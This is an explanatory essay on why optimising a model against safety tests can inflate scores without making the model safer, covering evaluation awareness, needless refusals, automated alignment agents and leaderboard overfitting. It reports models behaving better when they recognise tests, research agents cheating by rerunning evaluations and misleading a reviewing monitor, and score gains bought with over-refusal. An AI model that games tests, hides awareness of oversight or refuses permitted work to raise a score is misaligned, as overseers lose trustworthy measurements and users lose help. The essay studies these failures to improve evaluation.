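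Training on the average of the safety and helpfulness scores did not avoid the trade-off between them. This may be because few pairs differed enough in their average score. The two evaluators produced 2,093 and 3,580 such pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for safety alone. Refusals did not account for all of the lost helpfulness. For example, after safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B responded to the request about the diabetes drug by asking the user to confirm the dose, and this response scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

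Refusing isn't always safe, either. One ToolEmu task asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and Plaut points out that refusing could be among the least safe responses.

The evidence on over-refusal is mixed for reweighting and related methods. Luo and colleagues' experiment with replaced answers made a model look much more prone to needless refusals on one benchmark and less prone on another. Developers can avoid hiding the problem in a single score by testing harmful and harmless requests separately, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it had fewer excessive refusals than other recent Claude models.

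### Neglecting the risks outside the test

A developer can also improve on the tested risks at the expense of the others. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, describe this as a game between an evaluator and a model developer. The value of a model θ to society is

$$u(\theta) = \sum_{f} \mu(f)\, f(\theta)$$

where f is a task, f(θ) is the model's true performance on it, and μ(f) is how much the task matters in the real world. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test, the developer chooses whichever model scores best on the tasks in it.

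In this game, the safety score can improve without the model becoming safer even if nobody copies test prompts into the training data. Because f(θ) is the performance over all possible prompts for a task, the developer's score is completely accurate for the tested tasks, but it covers too few tasks.

Suppose fraud, malware, self-harm and harassment each make up a quarter of the harmful requests a chatbot receives, and the test covers only fraud and malware. When all training examples have equal weight, the model refuses 80% of each kind of request. The weights must add up to one, so giving more weight to refusals of fraud and malware leaves less for the other examples. After tuning, the model refuses 95% of requests about fraud and malware and 60% of the rest. The ASR on the test falls from 20% to 5%, but the share of all harmful requests that succeed rises from 20% to 22.5%.

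Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed, published test with missing tasks, there is some combination of tasks and priorities where the developer's best choice is not the best for society. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how large the loss will be. If refusing fraud requests and refusing self-harm requests draw on the same ability, training on one could improve both.

The developer in the game specialises deliberately, but a weight search can have the same effect unintentionally, because the tested tasks are its only source of information. Truong and colleagues propose drawing tasks at random from a private set. This relies on the developer not knowing what the test will contain, so it can't work with prompts already used to tune the weights.

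One measure of coverage is whether existing safety benchmarks predict behaviour they don't test directly. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. The score was a judge model's prediction of how satisfied a simulated user would be with each answer. Half the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement or political flattery. In one conversation, a 23-year-old who wanted a modelling career asked about smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot replied, "I think you'd be a fool not to try".

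Eshuijs and colleagues then used a different judge to measure how much worse each model treated these users than the others. The table shows the rank correlation between that gap and several earlier measurements. Higher benchmark scores are meant to indicate safer models, so a useful safety benchmark should correlate strongly and negatively with the gap.

| Measurement | Life-coach chatbot | General advice | Political questions |
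|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Jailbreak benchmarks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| DiscrimEval (discrimination) | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Model size | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |

Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, predicted almost nothing. Sycophancy scores, which measure whether a model avoids telling people what they want to hear, predicted results well for general advice but not for the life coach. The correlation for DiscrimEval changed direction between settings. With 11 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate relationships. It also measured models after further training for user satisfaction, not after tuning to a safety benchmark. Still, its results give little reason to assume that a better score on a refusal test will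 carry over to a different kind of harm.

### Recognising the test

A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Let r be the share of test prompts that the model recognises as a test, a its ASR on those prompts, and b its ASR on the rest. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{test}} = r\,a + (1-r)\,b$$

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests when it recognises them as tests, and to 12% when it doesn't. If it recognises 40% of the test prompts, its attack success rate (ASR) is 8%. If a new weighting of the training examples raises that share to 90%, the ASR drops to 3%, but the model still gives harmful answers to 12% of harmful requests from real users, who aren't testing it. A search based only on the ASR can't distinguish better test recognition from fewer harmful answers to unrecognised requests.

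A model may recognize safety tests more often even when nobody tunes it to them. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied a stage of its o3 model's training that aimed only to improve capabilities. The model was given tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of cases in which it wrote that it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

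Later training cut the model's rate of misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test that tempts it to falsify safety logs. Its rate of reasoning about oversight or grading also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that the model recognised a test without writing that it did. It found signs of evaluation awareness, written or unwritten, in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated behavioural tests, compared with about 0.3% of roughly 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness in an early version of the model, misbehaviour in the tests increased moderately. The largest change was a greater willingness to help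 people misuse the model, which is the behaviour a refusal test measures. Suppressing random patterns had smaller or insignificant effects. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness directly, though suppressing a pattern may also disturb other things the model does.

Evaluation awareness appears to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's count, awareness seemed to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. These figures count whole transcripts, so they aren't comparable with the 7.6% of turns. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’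 safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

Tests built from a few repeated scenarios may be especially easy to recognise. Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). The suite consisted of many variants of three scenarios, and in all three the model often wrote that it was being tested.

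Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always improve a model's score. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. A false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

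A smaller experiment seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding.

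Reweighting training examples could improve a safety score by making the model better at guessing the purpose of a test, if guessing the purpose matters more than noticing the test. This is an inference, because the experiments on test awareness all involved other kinds of training or changes to prompts.

### Can a proxy survive moderate tuning?

A safety score can still be a useful target. If a training set contains plainly harmful answers, lowering their weights should improve behaviour on nearly any test. SEAL improved on safety tests that were not used to tune its example weights, which supports this. The score may become less reliable later, when the easy improvements have run out and most of the remaining ways to lower the ASR involve cues, the judge or needless refusals.

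Some supporting evidence comes from OpenAI's work outside reweighting. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built tests from the failures it had observed and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. The tests were probably better proxies because they came from real use. But OpenAI added other safeguards at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much the tests contributed. Its researchers also warn, in their work on metagaming, that repeatedly turning observed failures into tests and improving models' results on them may favour models that reason about oversight.

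To find where a proxy stops working, a developer can save models during tuning and score each on both the steering test and a different test. Suppose the ASR on the steering test falls from 12% to 7% and then to 2%, while the ASR on paraphrased requests falls from 15% to 9% and then rises to 11%. The first stage of tuning made the model safer on both tests, but the second improved only the steering test score.

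Finding out why the scores diverged takes more specific comparisons, each of which should include an equally weighted model as a baseline.

| Possible reason for the lower ASR | Comparison | Result that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer behaviour | Other prompts, other judges and real use | Improvement on all of them | Data selection, on other test sets |
| Surface cues | The same requests without alarm words | Most of the gain disappears | A constructed example |
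| The judge's habits | The same answers, graded by people or under different instructions | Most of the gain disappears | An incident in other training |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that sound dangerous | More refusals | Mixed for replaced answers; a trade-off in Plaut's preference training |
| Narrow coverage | Kinds of harm missing from the steering test | No gain, or a loss | Theory, and weak benchmark correlations in Eshuijs and colleagues |
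| Test recognition | The same requests in realistic conversations, or with awareness suppressed | Most of the gain disappears | Other training, with effects in both directions |

The comparison with real use is the hardest of these comparisons to make before release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* approximates real use by starting from anonymised conversations with an earlier model, partly because ordinary test prompts may be unrepresentative and easy to recognise as tests.

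Several explanations can be true at once, so the size of each change matters as well as its direction. If tuning lowers the ASR by six points on the original prompts and by two points on careful paraphrases, about a third of the improvement remains when the wording changes. The developer can then check how much of that third remains under a different judge.

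## Is choosing a model by a safety test different from training on it?

Tuning can improve a safety score without making the model safer, so a developer might keep the test out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models. The test still influences which model people use. How much this reduces the score's reliability depends largely on how the developer produces the next model after a rejection.

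### A test that is right nine times out of ten

In 2025, a contributor to an online AI safety forum argued that choosing a model by a safety test is very different from training on the test. Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, but only 10% of them produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But for every misaligned model that fails, another model with almost the same parameters is just as misaligned and passes.

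The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, and runs the test only at the end. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and tries another random idea. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 give aligned models, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 give misaligned models, and 90 of those pass too, so half the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer in odds:

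$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}=1$$

Odds of 1 mean a 50% chance. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average to get one that does.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty to the training loss for failing the test. Training pushes every model towards passing, and the easiest way for a misaligned model to pass is a small change that leaves it misaligned. Nearly every model passes, and the chance that the developer has an aligned one stays at about 10%. This 10% is a judgement about how training would behave, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

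The contributor compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. A donor who asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker, but one who advertises the offer on a poster will probably pay someone who looked up the translation.

Choosing a model by a test helps much less if the test is weak and aligned models are rare. If only 1% of models are aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. Passing five such tests with independent errors would raise the chance to 24%. If misaligned models pass all five for the same reason, the five tests would do little better than one.

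The calculation also assumes that each idea works or fails independently. One reader thought it more likely that alignment is either easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt then still has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 10% if one model failed before it, and to about 1% if two did. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes, and ignores the failures, will be far too confident that the model is aligned.

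### When failures guide the next attempt

The contributor acknowledged that real validation rarely works by random rejection. Developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, which changes the pool the next model comes from. They may find training data that makes models safer, or data that only helps misaligned models pass the safety test. The table gives invented figures for each case.

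| How the developer uses the test | Models that are aligned | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects failures from a fixed pool | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Learns from failures how to make models safer | 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Learns from failures how to get round the test | 10% | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| Trains on the test, which only teaches models to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
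| Trains on the test, which also makes models safer | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Of these numbers, the developer can observe only the share of models that pass. That share rises from 18% to 34% if the developer learns how to make models safer, and to 54% if they learn how to get round the test. A higher pass rate is therefore not evidence that the search is going well.

Developers also tend to pick the model with the best score instead of accepting any model that passes. Suppose 20 of 200 candidates are aligned and have an ASR of 5%, one misaligned candidate recognises the test and has an ASR of 0%, and the other 179 have ASRs above 6%. A developer who picks the lowest ASR is certain to get the misaligned candidate that recognises the test, compared with a 1 in 21 chance if they take the first candidate below 6%.

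### Why training on a test can still be worthwhile

One reply to the 2025 argument is that ordinary training losses contain many proxies for alignment, such as people's ratings of a model's answers. Developers can't avoid training on proxies, so they have to decide which ones to train on and which to keep for testing. Bayes' rule applies to both uses. Training on a test usually makes passing it weaker evidence, but may also increase the share of models that are aligned. In the example, if every model passes after such training, the developer is better off than with rejection as long as more than 50% of the models are now aligned.

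If each training run costs billions of dollars and the developer can afford two, the chance that at least one model passes is only 33%. A developer who must release something anyway may care more about improving the first model than about keeping the test informative.

Using a safety test to steer a model early in training could do more good than saving the test until the end. Early on, the model may be too weak to fake a good result, as a stronger version easily could, and its tendencies are not yet hard to change.

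Others accept training on several varied proxies but want to keep at least one measurement entirely separate. It is hard to know whether that measurement really is separate, because a reserved test that resembles the training proxies may have the same blind spots. One proposed experiment is to train a model against one of several misbehaviour detectors, then measure how much the misbehaviour decreased and how much worse the other detectors became at finding what was left.

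Both sides can accept the same formula but disagree about how easily training raises a test score without improving the model, and how often it does improve the model. The answer probably differs from test to test, and we can't work it out from thought experiments.

### Where reweighting falls between the two

Reweighting can resemble either choosing or training. If the developer draws 200 weightings at random and trains a model with each, the test results can't change any of those models. The developer can select a model that scores well without being safe only if the random draw produced one. If one weighting in 1,000 produces such a model, the chance that the 200 include at least one is about 18%.

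The Gaussian-process search that Zhao and colleagues used is somewhat closer to training, because it tries more weightings like those that scored well. But it adjusts only a few numbers, which limits how much it can overfit to a particular test.

A hypergradient method adjusts all 10,000 training-example weights in the direction that improves the safety score, so it doesn't depend on chance to find a high-scoring model. If a small change in the weights would produce a model that passes the test without being safe, the method can change the weights directly toward that result. The 2025 argument predicts that training on a test will fail in this situation.

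Even so, hypergradient tuning differs from training on the 200 prompts, because the model can only learn behaviours that some weighting of the 10,000 examples would teach. How much this limit helps depends on the dataset. If it contained hundreds of curt refusals, for example, the method could easily lower the ASR by upweighting them.

### Automated researchers with safety scores to improve

In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested what happens when a search learns from safety scores for days. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their automated researchers were AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to devise training methods and data that would fix a specific failure in a smaller model.

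The study covered ten failures. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. Read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the methods tried so far, and search the web for ideas.
2. Write a short paper describing a new method, before seeing any results.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring model, which rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model.
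4. Train the smaller model with the method for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator, which posts the scores where all five agents can see them.

The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. There were three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the agents tried to close as much as possible of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score of 1:

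$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{starting score}}{1 - \text{starting score}}$$

For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

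Another benchmark for each failure was hidden from the agents. The table shows what each hidden benchmark tested and how much of the gap the winning method closed on the visible benchmarks, according to Chen and colleagues.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed on visible benchmarks | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | Reward or ethics in text adventures |
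| Deception | Says what it knows is false, under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it processes | 79% | Agents using tools |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | A new kind of disguise |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its writing | 60% | Scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% | Cases under a European privacy law |
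| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | New text adventures |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user instead of holding to the truth | 26% | Conversations with false premises |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some hidden benchmarks were closely related to the visible ones. For example, those for power seeking and privacy were unused parts of benchmarks that the agents had worked on.

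Chen and colleagues then ran a more independent check with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to provoke bad behaviour. For each failure, they took the methods that led on the visible benchmarks and picked the one with the best hidden score. They point out that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set. The audits, however, had not influenced training or the choice of method. In the audits, the chosen methods made the models safer on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. The researchers then used the same methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements on the hidden benchmarks and in the audits carried over.

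These results suggest that a safety score can stay useful even when someone optimises it. The agents tried 1,601 methods and learned from every score, yet the winning methods still made models safer on tests the agents had never worked on.

#### The human baseline

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. For all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

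Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which inflates it, and the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they scored. Part of the agents' advantage may therefore come from seeing test results rather than from having better ideas. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference across 30 runs with one and 30 without.

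### One benchmark or several?

The improvements carried over less well when the agents had only one benchmark to work on. For prompt injection, a team that saw only one benchmark's scores closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks from the main experiment, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. But on the hidden benchmark of agents using tools, Chen and colleagues measured a 69% improvement. A method developed on a single benchmark can therefore generalise, but the developer can't rely on it doing so.

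Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team working on a different benchmark. They trained and scored 453 models in total. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then tested each team's winner on the other two teams' harmful-request benchmarks and on willingness to answer harmless prompts. For each team, one of these three measures rose and two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

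The developer with 200 harmful prompts is in much the same position as these teams, since the study's benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples. The agents received only scores, not gradients or test questions, so keeping a test out of the training loss evidently isn't enough to make improvements on it generalize. Chance alone is unlikely to explain gains this large. More plausibly, the methods improved performance on one benchmark's style of question without fixing the broader failure.

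Requiring progress on several benchmarks rules out many of these narrow solutions. The jailbreak agents in the main experiment had to handle role-play, rewording and meaningless strings of characters added to a request all at once, so a trick that worked on only one of these earned no credit. This resembles the advice to train on varied proxies, and the study is some of the best evidence for it. The approach would still fail if all the benchmarks shared a weakness.

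### The last improvements on the leaderboard

For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Petri's judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, and the table shows averages over 100 audits.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
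| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On both failures, most of the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better in the audit than the mid-ranked one, despite a much higher benchmark score. Methods near the bottom also improved their benchmark scores slightly, but on deception, the one the researchers audited left the model less safe than no training would have.

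Beyond a certain score, doing better on the benchmarks may no longer have indicated a safer model, which would fit the idea that a proxy becomes less informative the harder someone optimizes for it. But Chen and colleagues suggest that these small models may instead have been close to the safest behaviour they could reach in half an hour of training, or that the benefit may keep growing, but too slowly for four methods per failure to show it. A developer can't assume that halving the ASR again will improve safety as much as the first halving did.

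### Refusals, weak limits and cheating

Refusing more was often the easiest way to improve a safety score. In the single-benchmark jailbreak experiment, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 29% for those that passed. One of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless prompts.

Larger experiments showed the same pattern. Twelve agents spent a week improving GLM-4-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on ten kinds of failure at once. This time they used Petri as the score to raise. The best accepted model scored 21.6 on a combined measure of the gap closed. Another scored 48.0 but refused too many reasonable requests to be accepted under Chen and colleagues' rules. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

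The accepted winner barely passed the refusal check. Its refusal rating was slightly worse than the original model's, but the difference was just within the allowed uncertainty. A search through hundreds of candidates will tend to find models that only just satisfy the rules. In the main experiment, the winning methods reduced instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check on general abilities because it could only detect drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

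Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the cheating attempts became a winning method, and the only one to reach the top three of its leaderboard was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

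The count covers only the cheating that the monitoring found, and other projects have had less orderly results. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, automated researchers exploited the scoring in ways the company had not anticipated. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck is designing measures on which agents can improve without overfitting. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, reports that agents sometimes cheated brazenly when told to raise a score, and that they often misunderstood the purpose of the task.

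*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues consider their own task safer because fixes are tested on benchmarks rather than judged by fallible people. That removes one source of error, but benchmarks miss some faults too. After hundreds of rounds of selection on them, a model's remaining faults are likely to be ones the benchmarks don't measure.

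### How close is this to reweighting?

The agents could change the training objective, write new training data or edit the model's internal activity, and most of the successful methods combined several of these. They were not tuning example weights, so a gain on a hidden benchmark is evidence about searching with safety scores in general, but little evidence about what would happen if 10,000 separate weights were tuned.

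One smaller experiment came closer. The agents worked on sycophancy in a 2-billion-parameter model and could use only ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered public datasets. They could mix the datasets and choose or rank examples within them, which is a form of data selection. They closed 6.0% of the gap, compared with 26.4% when they could use any method. Letting them create new data did not help; they closed 4.5%. When they could also add a term to the loss that compared the model's answers with those of its original version, they closed 18.7%.

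These figures suggest that choosing examples may be a weak way to fix some failures. Luo and colleagues likewise found that changing answers worked better than changing weights. But each figure comes from a single run on one failure, and Chen and colleagues did not check the results on the hidden benchmark or in audits. The agents picked examples by reasoning and by trial and error. With about 150 attempts, they could not have fitted thousands of separate weights to the score, as a hypergradient method can.

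Another experiment also limited the agents to changing data. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. But here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score itself, so the 65% is a validation result.

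A direct test of reweighting would compare models trained with random example weights to models whose weights were tuned by hypergradients, using the same training examples and refusal prompts for both. Researchers would match models from the two sets by ASR, then compare them on hidden tests and in audits. If the hypergradient models were less safe there, that would be evidence that tuning thousands of example weights makes a test less reliable in the way the 2025 argument predicts for training.

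## How many times can one held-out test be used?

How long the 200 prompts stay useful depends largely on whether the developer lists the models in advance, as in a random search, or uses each result to choose the next one. A developer can compare hundreds of models from a fixed list with a modest loss of accuracy, but when each choice depends on earlier results, the reported score can be far from the truth. Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem, in which someone chooses each question after seeing earlier answers from the same data. People have reused popular tests for years with little harm, despite the field's worrying worst-case results.

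### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, ranks entrants on a public leaderboard. Entrants submit labels for a set of test items, and the site returns a score. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how an entrant who knows nothing about the task can get a high score. Suppose the task is to label 200 prompts as harmful or safe:

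1. Write many lists of 200 labels by flipping coins.
2. Submit every list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
4. For each prompt, submit the label that most of the kept lists give it.

Blum and Hardt call this a boosting attack. A kept list agrees with the correct labels on about 53% of the prompts by luck, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, also reverses every list that scores below 50%, so the vote can use every list. With 1,000 test items, this version raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The table gives expected scores for Zheng's version on 200 prompts.

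| Random lists | Best single list | Vote of all the lists |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57% | 60% |
| 100 | 59% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 96% |

On fresh prompts, all of these entries would score about 50%.

Picking the best single list is the fixed-list case from earlier, where the error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. The vote's error grows with k itself:

$$\text{fixed list: } \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{boosting attack: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

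Here n is the number of test items, and both formulas leave out constants. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first formula's value by 1.4 and the second's by 10, until the score reaches its ceiling. With a fixed list, the test results affect only which entry wins, whereas the attack uses all the earlier test results to build a new entry.

A weight search could do this by accident. Suppose the developer trains 100 models with random example weights, then averages the example weights of those with below-average ASRs. Some of these models were safer, and others did well on the 200 prompts by chance. Averaging keeps whatever the lucky models' weights had in common, so the next model's ASR may be lower partly because of chance results from dozens of earlier models.

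### An honest analyst can make the same mistake

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment without an attacker. An analyst has 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items, each with 10,000 numerical features and a label of +1 or −1. The labels are random, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new data.

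The analyst looks for features that correlate with the label in the training data, checks each one on the held-out data, and keeps those whose two correlations have the same sign and are large enough. The analyst then takes the 500 remaining features with the strongest training correlations, combines them by vote into a classifier, and tests it on the same held-out data. Its accuracy was over 63% on both the training and the held-out data, but 50% on fresh data.

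Here, checking features on held-out data selected the ones that happened to fit those 10,000 items. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and validation, wouldn't help, because the analyst would still choose features and judge the result using the same data.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits how much an analyst can learn about the held-out data. For a refusal test, the developer would need two sets of harmful prompts from the same source: an open set to use freely and a guarded set that only the algorithm can read. The developer chooses a threshold T and a budget B. For each model submitted:

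1. Compute the ASR on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than T, plus some random noise, return the ASR on the open set.
3. Otherwise, return the ASR on the guarded set with fresh noise added, and reduce B by one.
4. When B reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose T is 4 points. If a model has an ASR of 6% on the open set and 8% on the guarded set, the algorithm returns the open-set figure, 6%. After more tuning on the open prompts, a model might have ASRs of 2% and 9%. The algorithm then returns roughly 9% and spends one unit of the budget. The developer learns that the open set has become misleading, but gets only a noisy estimate of the ASR on the guarded set.

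The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any one person's data. Here, it makes the answers barely depend on any one prompt. This is a kind of stability, like the β-stability described earlier, with the advantage that it holds over a long series of adaptive queries.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all m answers are within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided the guarded set has at least roughly

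$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\Big\}$$

items, where β is the allowed chance of failure. The total number of queries appears only inside logarithms. The expensive queries are those where the developer has overfitted the open set, because only they use up the budget.

In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst's classifier from overfitting the held-out data. When 20 of the features carried real information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 4 points and less noise than their proof requires.

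### The Ladder

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's algorithm, doesn't need an open set. It keeps a record of the best score so far and changes it only after a clear improvement. For an ASR, with a step size η:

1. Compute the new model's ASR.
2. If it is lower than the record by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, return it, and make it the new record.
3. Otherwise, return the old record.

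If the record is 12% and η is 3 points, a model with an ASR of 10% gets the answer 12%, and one with an ASR of 8% gets 9%, which becomes the new record.

The record can change only about 1/η times, because the ASR can't fall below zero. Most answers therefore say only that nothing has changed, and the number of different histories a developer could see is fairly small. Blum and Hardt list every model that could arise in any of these histories and apply the fixed-list argument to all of them. With a suitable η, the error in the record is at most on the order of

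$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The guarantee covers only the best model submitted so far, which is enough for a developer who wants to know how good that model is.

Because η is hard to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It accepts an improvement only if it is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores. Suppose a new model fixes seven harmful answers out of 200 and introduces two. The ASR falls by 2.5 points and the standard error is about 1.5, so the record changes. If the model instead fixes five and introduces three, the ASR falls by 1 point and the standard error is about 1.4, so the record stays the same.

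Blum and Hardt ran the boosting attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 test items. Kaggle's usual method soon gave badly inflated scores, while the automatic Ladder's scores had only a small bias. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, which had shown hardly any overfitting. Although the Ladder holds back small improvements, it ranked the entrants almost the same as Kaggle had.

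### Attacks on the Ladder, and repairs

The boosting attack stalls against the Ladder because a new coin-flip list rarely beats the record. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, avoids this problem by using a subset of items whose labels the attacker already knows. The attacker answers many of these wrongly at first, then corrects a few at a time, so that each new list comes close to the record. Whether a list gets a new score then depends on how many of the unknown items it happens to get right, so the attacker can keep learning about those items from the Ladder's responses.

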